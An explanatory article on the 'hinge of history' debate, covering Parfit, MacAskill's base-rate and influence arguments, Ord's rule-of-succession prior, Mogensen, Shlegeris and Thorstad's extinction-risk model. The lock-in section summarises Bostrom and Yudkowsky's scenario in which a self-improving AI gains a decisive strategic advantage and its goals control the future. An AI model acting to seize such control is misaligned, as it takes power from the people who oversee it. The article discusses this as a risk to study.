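# The hinge of history debate: whether the present is the most influential time

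## What it means to call a time the most influential

The hinge of history is a hypothetical period in which people have far more influence over the long-term future than people at other times. The phrase comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who believed the present is such a period. The question matters to people who want to improve the distant future with limited money and time. They have reason to spend now if the present is the hinge, but they may do more good by saving if a better time lies ahead. EA Forum's *Hinge of history*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists Parfit, the philosopher Toby Ord and the writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky as explicit supporters of the claim. It describes the claim as arguably implicit in the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced artificial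 intelligence.

### Parfit's remarks

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that the part of moral theory dealing with future generations is the most important, because the next few centuries will matter more than any others in human history. *On What Matters* (2011) contains the famous sentence "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit argued briefly there that the discoveries of the last two centuries have made the world change faster than ever before, and that people will soon have still greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they act wisely for a few centuries, Parfit wrote, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy.

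Parfit went further in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, saying that by then it seemed fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. If so, only humanity could found a galaxy-wide civilisation that lasted for billions of years, with lives much better than most human lives have been, and the present may be the most critical period in the history of the universe, not just of humanity. What's critical, Parfit said, is that "we could blow it, we could end it."

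MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, points out that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it, while discussing other topics. Parfit gave one short argument in the 2015 talk. He said that several things could end human history soon, the simplest being a very large asteroid, and that the danger will have passed once people settle other planets. He thought nuclear war was probably not one of these things. The asteroid is an odd example for a claim about the present, because the Earth has always faced asteroids. But people can now do something about them, and that idea is central to MacAskill's version of the claim.

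All three remarks make most sense in light of longtermism, the view that the value of our actions depends in large part, or mainly, on how they affect the very long-run future. Longtermists count a life in the distant future as much as a life today, and since civilisation could last for billions of years and settle a great many solar systems, they expect nearly all value to lie in the far future. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that longtermists increasingly defend their view by pointing to dangers that could prevent those future generations from existing.

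### Two views on which the claim would be true

Even if the future is vast, the present is special only if something happens around now that settles how the future goes. MacAskill knows of two worldviews that imply such an event.

The time of perils is a limited period of unusually high extinction risk. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who suggested in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that on many worlds intelligent life might evolve and then, through science, gain the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations would limit what they may do and survive, while others would perish. On this view, humanity entered the period when it built nuclear weapons, and synthetic biology will soon make it possible to create pathogens that could kill everyone. The period would end within a few centuries, either because people become wise enough to manage their technology or because they have spread to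 several planets and no single disaster can reach them all.

Ord gave this view its fullest defence in *The Precipice* (2020), which covers more than extinction. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), he defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and puts the chance of such a catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century.

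Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, state the time of perils hypothesis in two parts: extinction risk is elevated now, and if humanity survives this era, the risk will fall permanently and substantially. The fall is essential because without it, reducing risk today achieves much less. If the risk stayed at 10% a century forever, humanity would complete about nine more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that figure to ten. The extra century would be worthwhile, but it is far less than the billions of years that longtermists have in mind. If the risk is high now and will be higher later, the later period may be more important. MacAskill adds the condition that people must be able to do an unusual amount about the risk. A high risk that nobody could reduce would have no bearing on what anyone ought to do.

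The other worldview is value lock-in, an event after which one set of values controls the future indefinitely. MacAskill associates it mainly with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who expect artificial intelligence beyond the human level to cause it. In their account, people build an AI system that can improve its own intelligence, with each improvement making the next one easier, and within perhaps days or weeks it surpasses all of humanity combined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the first such system might well gain a decisive strategic advantage, so that its goals would determine how all the accessible resources of the universe are used. Those goals would reflect human values only if its makers had succeeded in aligning it with them. Bostrom therefore called aligning such a system "probably the last challenge we will ever face."

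On the lock-in view, nearly everything that matters for the fate of the universe happens within a few decades or a century, so a graph of influence over time would be close to a single spike. Earlier people can matter only by preventing extinction before the lock-in or by shaping the values of those alive when it happens. The time of perils is less sharply bounded and could last for several centuries. Humanity could also survive the perils and still lock in bad values, so someone who accepts both views has two separate risks to worry about.

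### MacAskill's definition of influence

Words like "important" and "critical" are too vague to settle whether either view makes the present special in a way that should change anyone's behaviour. MacAskill first proposed a replacement in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* It counts one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an additional unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second, given that the recipient must spend it on direct work and may not invest it. The later chapter makes this a quantity by defining a time's influence (MacAskill's word is "influentialness") as how much expected good one unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time.

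Influence in MacAskill's sense is the scale factor h(t) in a model of the timing of philanthropy by the economist Philip Trammell. The model uses an isoelastic function. In its usual form, spending an amount x at time t does good equal to h(t) · x^(1−η) / (1−η), where η (a number other than 1) sets how fast the returns to spending diminish and h(t) reflects the opportunities available at that time. Because h(t) is separate from x, a time does not become influential merely because donors are richer then.

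MacAskill assigns influence to a person at a particular time, not just to the time, because people alive at the same time have different opportunities. Even if the present offers excellent opportunities to protect the long-run future, a farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic cannot act on them. Defining influence this way lets people also use the model to consider who should receive resources.

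Influence in MacAskill's sense measures what a person could do, which is far from the ordinary meaning of the word. He imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and had the chance to talk him out of entering politics, but let it pass. Although that person changed nothing, they were still highly influential by MacAskill's definition.

Influence also depends on what people know. Suppose a hunter-gatherer once had an opportunity to shape the entire future of humanity but had no way of knowing it. MacAskill calls such a time "pivotal". It was not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned extra resources into expected good. The present could likewise be pivotal without being influential, if great opportunities exist but nobody yet understands them well enough to use them. People in a later century could have more influence than people today, despite having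 poorer opportunities, if their scientific and moral knowledge were much better. So when MacAskill denies that this is the most influential time, he is not denying that momentous things are happening.

MacAskill calculates "expected good" using the probabilities of the person deciding now, even when the comparison is with future people who will have better evidence. He borrows the method decision theorists use to value information. Suppose you think you have a 60% chance of deciding well how to use some resources, and that some future person would have an 80% chance. If deciding well is worth 1 unit of value and deciding badly is worth nothing, the resources are worth 0.6 units in your hands and 0.8 in theirs. You should therefore pass them on, and be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to do it.

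The same reasoning applies when the options themselves change. Suppose your best option today is worth 1 unit, and a future person has an even chance of finding an option worth 2 or having nothing better than 0.5. The expected value of handing over the resources is 1.25, so handing them over is better. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the expected value falls to 0.65, and spending them yourself is better. MacAskill admits that this way of thinking is somewhat cold-hearted, since it treats future people, and your own later self, as machines for turning resources into good outcomes.

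MacAskill's definition excludes investment. Otherwise, earlier people would nearly always count as more influential, because anyone who can invest at a reliably positive return can pass a larger sum to a more influential later generation and be credited with what it achieves. When MacAskill says that people in the past had less influence than people today, he means that they could do less good by spending directly, and he leaves open how much they could have done by saving. Investment here includes both money and time spent increasing the number of people who share one's altruistic aims.

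### The hinge claim and its restricted form

MacAskill's hinge claim is that, by this definition, we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He acknowledges that "among the very most" is vague and suggests the million most influential people as one possible cutoff. The claim can be true only if the future turns out to be vast, but it is not a claim that civilisation is sure to survive.

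Parfit's claim concerned the next few centuries, whereas MacAskill's concerns people alive today. MacAskill thinks Parfit would probably have accepted only the conditional claim that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential people ever. Since it is hard to believe that humanity is almost certain to destroy itself, this would still have committed Parfit to giving the hinge claim a probability above 10%, which MacAskill considers far too high. MacAskill narrowed the period deliberately, because a donor deciding what to do this year has reason to save whether the most influential time is a century or a thousand years away. The donor has reason to spend only if influence is far greater now than it will be after the donor's death.

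Against the objection that this standard is too demanding, MacAskill argues that people should act differently if the present is merely an enormously influential time rather than the most influential one ever. If a later time will be more influential, longtermists have an obvious alternative to spending now, which is to invest their resources for use then. MacAskill also thinks that not everyone can adopt the weaker claim. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a decisive moment for the whole future, so anyone who finds it hard to believe that we are among the most influential people ever must reject their story too.

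Greg Lewis raised a different objection in a comment on the 2019 post. A donor cannot send money to the past, and probably cannot send it a million years ahead. Lewis argued that someone deciding what to do should therefore compare the present only with times that resources can reach, perhaps the next 1,000 years. MacAskill accepts the point and states a restricted hinge claim, which compares us only with the people who will live over that period. This claim is easier to believe because those people may number from billions to hundreds of billions, far fewer than the trillions upon trillions who would live if humanity settled other stars. MacAskill does not think it is what Parfit meant, since saying that the next few centuries matter more than the rest of a single millennium would be a modest claim.

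He still gives three reasons to consider the original claim. If thinking about the whole of history makes the Bostrom and Yudkowsky story less credible, people who had planned around that story should change their plans. The past may also help us understand what makes a time influential. If the founding of the world religions was an influential time, the birth of new ideologies may be one in future. Finally, nobody can be certain that resources will never last beyond 1,000 years. A fund that did might come to own a significant share of the world's wealth, so even a very small chance of success could have great expected value.

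These are fair reasons for historians and forecasters to care about the unrestricted claim. For a donor, Lewis's objection looks decisive except for that last small chance, and the restricted claim is the one that matters when deciding whether to spend or save. The hinge claim is useful instead as a test of whether the larger stories about humanity's place in time are believable.

### Whether anyone needs the concept

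Other writers have defined the hinge differently, and the variety of definitions has prompted doubts about the whole idea. In *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, a survey article in the journal *Political Philosophy*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) examine six definitions from philosophers, futurists and activists, and add one of their own based on decision theory. They argue that a good definition should put human agency at its centre, be relevant to decisions, and have implications for the use of resources. None of the definitions fully meets all three criteria. They conclude that the metaphor is powerful as rhetoric, but that attempts to make it precise either remain vague or give no guidance anyone could act on.

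MacAskill designed his definition to guide decisions about resources, and the main difficulty is applying it. A donor has to estimate how much good a unit of resources will do two hundred years from now, which means guessing what people will know and what options they will have by then. The examples with 60% and 80% avoid this difficulty because MacAskill supplies the numbers.

Roussos and colleagues also argue that the case for urgent action does not depend on the concept. They hold that existential risks warrant urgent attention today whether or not the present is the most critical moment in history, and that it is more productive to work on specific risks and decisions. This is persuasive for many people who face such decisions. A health ministry considering whether to pay for early warning of new pathogens needs to know how large the danger is and how far the money would reduce it, and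 ranking the centuries would not help. A foundation with an endowment, however, has to choose each year between spending its money and keeping it, so it must judge whether the money will do more good now or later, even if it never uses the word "hinge".

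## Whether the claim is improbable from the start

If the future is vast, the hinge claim implies that the present is more influential than an enormous number of other times. MacAskill argues that we should think this extremely unlikely before looking at any evidence, and that the evidence is much too weak to change our minds. Ord and other critics agree that the evidence could not overcome a prior probability as low as MacAskill's, but they think he has chosen the wrong prior.

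### The base-rate argument

The argument starts from what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the people who ever live. So in a population of n people, your prior probability of being among the m people with the most of any quality is m/n. For example, if all you know about yourself is that you live in Scotland, which has 5.4 million people, the chance that you are one of its 100 funniest is 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to influence.

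MacAskill then estimates how many people are still to come. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which leaves room for 10,000 trillion more people even at only a billion per century. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with the same population around each, there would be a trillion trillion more people. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion. He also gives a far more cautious estimate of 100 trillion people to come, which makes the probability 1 in 100 million, about the chance of winning a lottery.

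Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. The usual measure of its strength is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds, the odds after taking the evidence into account. (In a footnote, MacAskill mistakenly defines the Bayes factor with the formula for the posterior odds, but this does not affect his calculation.) Raising the claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million.

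By comparison, a randomised controlled trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, under reasonable assumptions, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments for the time of perils and for value lock-in are informal. They mostly don't rest on data or well-understood mechanisms, and few outsiders have examined them closely. MacAskill sees no reason to give them three million times the weight of a good trial.

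The argument is much weaker against the restricted hinge claim. If 100 billion people live over the next 1,000 years, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000. If each of the ten centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is 1 in 10. MacAskill still thinks the restricted claim is unlikely, but believing it doesn't require an extremely large Bayes factor.

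### Why MacAskill calls the claim fishy

Enormous Bayes factors are more common than the comparison with medical trials suggests. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it out, the chance of any exact sequence is about 1 in 10^68, yet one look is enough to make you believe the sequence you see. MacAskill replies to this example that the hinge claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely. It is like dealing the cards in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit in turn. You would then suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack, even if you had been 99.9999% sure that someone had, because a one-in-a-million chance of an unshuffled pack is a far better explanation than a 1 in 10^68 coincidence.

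A result is fishy when another reasonably plausible explanation makes it likely. For the hinge claim, that explanation is bad reasoning. People notice the events around them more easily than those of the distant past or future, and those who want the world to take extinction risk seriously have a motive to overstate it. The ancient Chinese philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to unify China at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill concludes that when a chain of reasoning implies that we live at the most influential time ever, the reasoning is more likely to contain an error than the conclusion is to be true.

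In his 2019 post, MacAskill roughly estimated how much the evidence should raise the prior. He assumed that people at the true hinge would be certain to see evidence for it, and that people in 1% of other centuries would see equally convincing evidence. He thought 1% conservative, given how momentous the rise of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars must have seemed. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises his 2019 prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000. After considering some general features of the present, such as rapid growth and humanity's confinement to one planet, he put the probability that this is the most influential century at 0.1% to 1%, but called the range "very made-up and very unstable". He also mentioned that we might be living in a computer simulation, since our descendants would have most reason to simulate the most influential times, but he was reluctant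 to rely much on this argument.

One commenter pointed out that people have also made the opposite mistake. Lucretius and Isaac Newton noticed rapid progress around them and explained it away by arguing that the world or humanity was young and had a lot left to invent. MacAskill answered that such cases do not justify a high probability for the hinge claim. He is right, but they do make it harder to claim that people have only ever exaggerated the importance of their own time.

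### Ord's falling prior

Ord replied in a comment on the 2019 post that MacAskill's conclusion depended mostly on his choice of prior. MacAskill had spread the probability evenly over all the centuries up to some end point. Ord argued that when the possible dates extend into the future without limit, the probability should shrink the further ahead one looks. Lock-in and extinction give a particular reason for this, because each can happen only once. If the chance is 10% in every century that begins without the event, the chance that it happens in the first century is 10%, in the second 9% and in the third 8.1%.

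Nobody knows the real chance of lock-in or extinction per century, so Ord used a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for unknown proportions. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) gives the derivation. Laplace initially treated every proportion between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If n cases have all fit a pattern, the next one fits with probability (n+1)/(n+2) and is the first exception with probability 1/(n+2). In Ord's version, each century without lock-in or extinction is a case that fits. Ord slightly prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to proportions near 0 and 1 and makes the probability of a first exception 1/(2n+2).

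*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no such event has happened yet, the chance of one this century is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 by the Jeffreys prior. Ord then argued for counting lives instead of years. About one in twenty of the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by this measure the coming century counts as a twentieth of human history, and the chance rises to about 5%, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior. Another commenter counted the total years people have lived and got a figure between 1 in 14 and 1 in 7.

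If the prior is 5%, fairly ordinary evidence could raise the probability above 10%. Ord added that someone who merely gave his prior some weight would also end up well above MacAskill's figure. For example, giving Ord's 5% a weight of 10% makes the combined prior at least 1 in 200, and a Bayes factor of about 22 would raise that to 1 in 10.

### MacAskill's objections and Ord's answers

MacAskill replied that he and Ord were assigning probabilities to different claims. Ord was asking whether lock-in or extinction would happen this century, and MacAskill was asking whether he was one of the most influential people ever. Lock-in or extinction could be likely this century without MacAskill being one of those people, if nobody today can do anything about it but people later can. MacAskill also thought that Laplace's rule gave absurd answers to questions like his own. By that rule, the first person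 ever should be 50% sure of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew billions more would follow.

Ord answered that he would not use the rule for every superlative in a population of known size. It suits cases where the number of people to come is radically uncertain, or where one occurrence prevents later ones. This also addresses MacAskill's example of a world in which exactly three people will ever live. The rule gives the first person a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3, and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1, because one of the three must be the most influential. For an event such as lock-in, a total of 3/4 makes sense, because the remaining 1/4 is the chance that it never happens in their lifetimes. Ord's rule therefore measures the chance of an event that would probably bring influence with it, not influence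 itself.

The result also depends on when the count begins. MacAskill listed the information age, the industrial revolution, the start of civilisation and the origin of mammals as possible starting points, each giving a different answer. Ord replied that within human history the choice makes little difference if one counts lives, because early populations were small. Starting as late as the industrial revolution would raise the probability, since fewer uneventful lives would have gone before. The objection therefore weakens Ord's case mainly if the count should include animals other than humans.

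MacAskill was less confident about his last worry, but it led to a larger change. Laplace's rule gives the same probability to a lock-in of any values as to a lock-in of specifically utilitarian, Kantian or fascist values. Adding up enough specific cases would make some kind of lock-in almost certain. Ord agreed this was a problem and suggested first judging how long each type of event would take to have an even chance of happening, then using the rule only to adjust for the time that has passed without it. This removes the inconsistency, but the result now depends on someone's judgement about lock-in, so the rule no longer produces a probability from near ignorance.

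Another reader asked how likely Ord's prior made it that the most influential century was already in the past. Ord said the probability was quite high. Applied century by century, Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the event. Ord admitted that this counted against the prior, though he did not think it quite ruled the prior out.

MacAskill pointed out that such a long wait should also make us favour priors on which the event is much rarer. This weakens Ord's argument about giving his prior some weight. If someone starts with a 10% weight on Laplace's rule and the rest on a prior that gives almost no chance of an event so far, 2,000 centuries without the event reduce the 10% to about 1 in 18,000. Ord accepted that this updating would lessen or even remove the effect he had described.

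By then Ord was relying on a weaker claim, that the prior should fall over time at some unknown rate. He acknowledged that this supports neither MacAskill's extreme figure nor his own 5%. But he also argued that MacAskill's minuscule prior implies that extinction or lock-in this century is almost impossible, whatever the evidence, because a century in which humanity died out would have a decent chance of being the most influential. Ord compared MacAskill's reasoning to that of Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who is so sure of a principle about observers that he tells physicists not to bother running an experiment.

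### Mogensen and the length of the future

MacAskill can avoid Ord's charge by saying that his claim concerns only worlds with a vast future, and so has no bearing on how likely extinction is. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this is no longer the idea Parfit had in mind, since Parfit's hinge is a period in which survival is especially uncertain. MacAskill's claim implies that humanity will survive for a very long time, so if we knew it was true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

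Mogensen instead says that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which someone who fears extinction can also accept. But the base-rate argument then fails. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. For any given N, the self-sampling assumption gives a probability of 1/N of being among the million most influential people. Averaging over the possible values of N gives the expected value of 1/N, written E(1/N), and not one divided by the expected population, 1/E(N).

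Your chance of being the tallest person in a room can be much higher than one divided by the average number of people it might hold. Suppose a room is equally likely to hold two people or a million, and you are in it. Your chance of being the tallest is about 25%, because there is a 50% chance that the room holds only two people, and in that case you have a 50% chance of being the taller. Dividing one by the average number of people would give about 1 in 500,000.

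Mogensen supposes that humanity has a 10% chance of ending with the people alive today, whom he counts as 7.7 billion. That possibility contributes 10% × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the probability. The other 90% adds almost nothing if the future is vast. The total is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

At least 100 billion people have already lived, and counting them as well as future people would limit the prior to 1 in 100,000. But this does not justify a low prior, because nobody can send money to people in the past. Mogensen adds that MacAskill believes we have more influence than they did.

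William Kiely had raised a similar objection in the comments on the 2019 post. In one of his examples, humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct this century and otherwise lasts for 1,000 centuries. The prior that this century is the most influential of those remaining is then 10% plus 90% × 1/1,000, or 10.09%. MacAskill conceded that he had "messed up" the original calculation, but replied that being the most influential person in a small population matters much less than being the most influential in a huge one, so longtermists should consider only the worlds with a long future. In March 2020 he corrected the post to say that if civilisation lasts n centuries, the prior for this one is 1/n.

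Nearly all of both Kiely's 10.09% and Mogensen's 1 in 77,000 comes from the world in which this century is the last. Kiely answered that such worlds still matter, since the future may be short only because people failed to act. This fits MacAskill's definition, which counts people as influential even if they let a great opportunity pass, so a generation that could have secured a vast future but died out instead would have had enormous influence.

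However, part of MacAskill's reply still holds. Suppose that there is a 10% risk of extinction and that people today can do a great deal about it. If humanity survives and spreads to the stars, these people will probably rank near the top of a vast population in influence, which the self-sampling assumption makes very improbable. Mogensen's correction shows that the prior cannot rule out extinction, or our being the most influential members of a short-lived species, but the chance that we are pivotal and also have a vast future ahead remains tiny.

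A commenter put this problem to Ord, who replied with a prior based on the astrophysicist Richard Gott's doomsday argument, which gives an x% chance that we are among the first x% of all people. On this prior, a future ten times larger is about ten times less likely but contains ten times as many people. Each tenfold increase therefore adds the same amount to the expected population, which makes the expected population infinite. Ord said this result might be brittle, since it depends on the population having no upper limit. Even if it holds, it gives longtermists a reason to act on a small chance of great influence but does not make that chance larger.

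### How early we live

The chance that we are among the most influential people becomes much larger once we take into account when we live. In 2020 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that the real surprise about our situation is how early we are. If there will be a trillion trillion people, the prior probability of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. The probability of being among the 10 billion most influential is 1 in 100 trillion, only ten times smaller. So anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that we are influential should demand almost as much evidence that we are early. Yet if the future is vast, we plainly are early, unless we are living in a simulation.

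Bayes' theorem makes the comparison exact while keeping the self-sampling assumption. If the most influential people are the top 10 billion, the probability that an early person is among them equals the probability that one of them is early, divided by ten. If half of them live early, each early person has a 5% chance of being one of them. With a cutoff of a million people, the chance is 1 in 200,000. But a donor who is rich, well educated and concerned about the far future already knows that they are unusual among early people.

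Shlegeris thought it reasonable to expect early times to be influential, even without knowing that we live in one. His reasons resemble those for the time of perils: a small population on one planet is easier to wipe out, and the technology to destroy humanity may arrive before the technology to protect it. He concluded that MacAskill's argument gives us reason to doubt that we are early (the future may be short, or we may be in a simulation) but little reason to doubt that early people have influence. He added that the argument counts against saving for the distant future. If investments could grow for that long, early people would have far better opportunities than almost everyone else, which would be just as suspicious.

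MacAskill, who later changed his mind about the hinge claim as a whole, replied in 2020 that being early was an enormous reason to raise the probability, though by less than Ord's rule implied. He also agreed that if one gives some weight to several patterns of influence over time, it is no longer extremely unlikely that the most influential people come early. He thought early people can affect everyone who comes after them and might be able to lock in the future, but later people inherit the knowledge built up in the meantime.

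## Whether influence is still rising or peaks about now

MacAskill also makes an argument against the hinge claim that does not depend on one's prior. He says people's influence has risen over the centuries, mainly because they have learned more and gained better opportunities. Both trends should continue, so the people who could inherit our resources should have more influence than we do.

### Influence in 1600, 1920 and 1970

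MacAskill imagines a well-educated European in 1600 who can either spend money on doing good or pass it on to people today. He thinks we should want the European to pass it on. Someone in 1600 had few ways to affect the long-run future. An asteroid or a supervolcano could have killed everyone, but nobody knew about these dangers or could have done anything about them. Educated people believed that witches could summon storms, that werewolves lived in Belgium and that piles of straw produced mice.

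MacAskill gives most weight to the moral beliefs of people in 1600. They thought that women and people of other races and religions mattered less than European Christian men, and they accepted slavery as natural. Even a generous person would have had priorities that most people now reject. He allows one possible exception, that they could shape the values of their time, which religious institutions might then have preserved for centuries.

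The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer, because people could have foreseen some of the risks from new technology. But they could do little about AI or engineered pathogens. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s and reached a consensus on human-caused climate change between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, which studies the value of bringing more people into existence, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill doubts that anyone without that work would reliably have put preventing extinction ahead of other good causes.

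He also considers people trying to help their own contemporaries, a case that ought to favour the past because the world was poorer and the need greater. But in the 1920s nobody could supply cheap lifesaving medicines to the world's poorest people. By the 1970s donors could. Eradicating smallpox turned out to be an enormous bargain, but donors had no reliable way to identify such successes in advance.

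We still have much to learn, including how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone and how to weigh a tiny chance of enormous value. MacAskill points out that Parfit himself thought secular ethics was at a very early stage and might still make great progress. If it does, later people will know better what to aim for, and some of our best-intended efforts may be doing harm. MacAskill expects learning to slow eventually, so influence would not rise forever.

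The argument that influence is still rising assumes, questionably, that knowledge and opportunities will keep growing together. A generation born after a lock-in might know far more than we do but have nothing important left to decide. The trend since 1600 is good evidence about the future only if no lock-in interrupts it, and people who believe the hinge claim think one might.

### Mogensen's objections

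Mogensen finds it surprising that influence could rise at all, because causes come before their effects and so earlier people should have more control over history than later ones. He suggests that the claim makes sense only because MacAskill's definition excludes investment. Much of what past people achieved came through shaping the opportunities, abilities and aims of later generations, and MacAskill can count that as investment. MacAskill answers that the advantage of being earlier is small, since the first person ever to live has only twice as many lives ahead as the median person.

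Mogensen also asks whose beliefs determine the expected good. MacAskill says he uses our own probabilities. By our probabilities, a donor in 1600 could have saved many lives by persuading midwives to wash their hands. The donor's ignorance made that choice unlikely but no less valuable. Moral error raises the same problem. MacAskill measures what people could do, whether or not they do it, so bad values should not reduce anyone's influence.

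To fix this, Mogensen proposes asking how much good past people would have done if they had tried to do the most good, an idea he credits to a referee and to Ben Eggleston. We would use their beliefs, including their moral beliefs, to predict what they would have chosen, and our own beliefs to judge the value of that choice. This seems right for MacAskill's purpose, because a donor deciding whether to give money needs to predict what the recipient will do with it.

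The line between direct spending and investment is harder to draw. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but treats shaping the values of one's age as a possible source of direct influence. Mogensen sees no clear reason to separate the two. The obvious definition of investment, spending for the sake of a distant result, would cover nearly everything longtermists do, since nearly all of it is aimed at distant results. The question of whether to invest would then be trivial.

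Even a clear rising trend in direct influence might not favour saving. Someone in 1600 had poor opportunities for direct spending, but probably had poor opportunities for investment too. Mogensen supposes that the two have always been exactly equal in value and have risen together, in which case the trend gives no reason to prefer saving today. This is possible but odd, because if direct spending will do more good later, and invested money survives and grows until then, investing should do more good than spending now. The two would stay equal only if the losses from waiting cancelled the gains. The trend is therefore incomplete evidence for saving, because a donor also has to know how much of the money will last.

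### One planet and fast growth

MacAskill grants that two features of the present are strong evidence for the hinge claim, one of which is that humanity lives on a single planet. If humanity ever settles other stars, nearly everyone who ever lives will live afterward. Until then, one disaster could reach everybody, and any given sum of money is an unusually large share of total wealth. A person can also communicate with almost anyone else instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star system would take four years.

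He thinks this should raise the probability of the claim a lot, but he also argues that spreading to other planets would not reduce the risk of extinction very much. The yearly chance of a large asteroid collision is about one in a hundred million, astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across, and humans would probably survive an impact anyway. Ord attributes almost two-thirds of this century's existential risk to misaligned AI, and an AI that could destroy humanity on one planet could probably do so on two. He adds that people may stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, in which case living on a single planet would not make this century special.

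The other feature is fast growth, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument for the claim. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which cannot last. At only 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would grow by a factor of about 10^86, or 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So the present belongs to a short, unusual period in which people discover new technologies quickly, including any that could decide the future. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of very fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

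However, a period of ten thousand years is too long to help a donor decide when to give. MacAskill objects that fast growth does not distinguish this century from the next few. Fast growth may also make longtermists less effective, because rapid change makes long-term plans unreliable. In a stable world, they can plan far ahead and take up projects that everyone else neglects.

### Thorstad's model of extinction risk

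The time of perils view depends on the risk falling, so it matters whether settling other planets would lower it. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the common belief that reducing extinction risk is enormously valuable when the risk is high. He assumes a 20% risk this century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six.

Suppose that each century has a value of v if humanity survives it, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

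v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r.

At 20% this comes to 4v, or four expected centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to 5v, so the gain is one century, as in the earlier example with a risk of 10%. In a post on the Practical Ethics blog, Thorstad gives the general result that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v. This value does not depend on r, because a higher r means more danger to remove now but a shorter expected future to save.

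The result changes if risk falls after this century. If the risk is s in every later century, removing this century's risk is worth v × r/s. If r is 20% and s is 0.1%, the gain equals the value of 200 centuries, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero. Nearly all the value of acting now therefore comes from assuming that later centuries are much safer. Even a small risk makes a long future unlikely if it persists. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, which rejects Thorstad's conclusion, notes that the 0.1% a year assumed in the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years.

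The dangerous period must also be short. If it lasted fifty centuries with a 20% risk in each, humanity would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, reducing risk is overwhelmingly valuable if the period lasts less than fifty centuries, the risk then falls below 1% a century, and each century is worth more than the one before. Thorstad considers three arguments that this will happen and finds none convincing.

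A risk that rises, then falls almost to zero and stays there, is a strange pattern, and anyone who relies on it should explain the fall. But the alternatives are strange too. The risk cannot always have been 20% a century, because humanity would almost certainly not have lasted 2,000 centuries. If it has risen recently, it could fall again.

Thorstad's model treats every catastrophe as extinction, so it does not directly address value lock-in. Someone who improved the values that control the future would make every later century better. But the size of that benefit also depends on extinction risk falling, because at a constant 20% per century there would be only about four later centuries.

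### MacAskill's change of mind

In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill said he now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and even more so the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities increase very rapidly and new technology soon follows. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked what had happened to his doubts about the hinge of history.

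MacAskill answered by contrasting what forecasters call the outside view and the inside view. His old argument took the outside view, starting from how unlikely it is to live at a crucial moment and from a rate of technological progress that had been stable for a century. People who take the inside view study the causes at work in the particular case. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of the coronavirus seriously could see that life was about to change dramatically, although most long-running trends suggested otherwise.

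After writing his sceptical piece, MacAskill informally compared the predictions of both approaches. He concluded that certain people he knew who reasoned from causes had "consistently had the right answer" on questions such as the pandemic, the date of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. Some of them had also bet their own money and done far better than the market.

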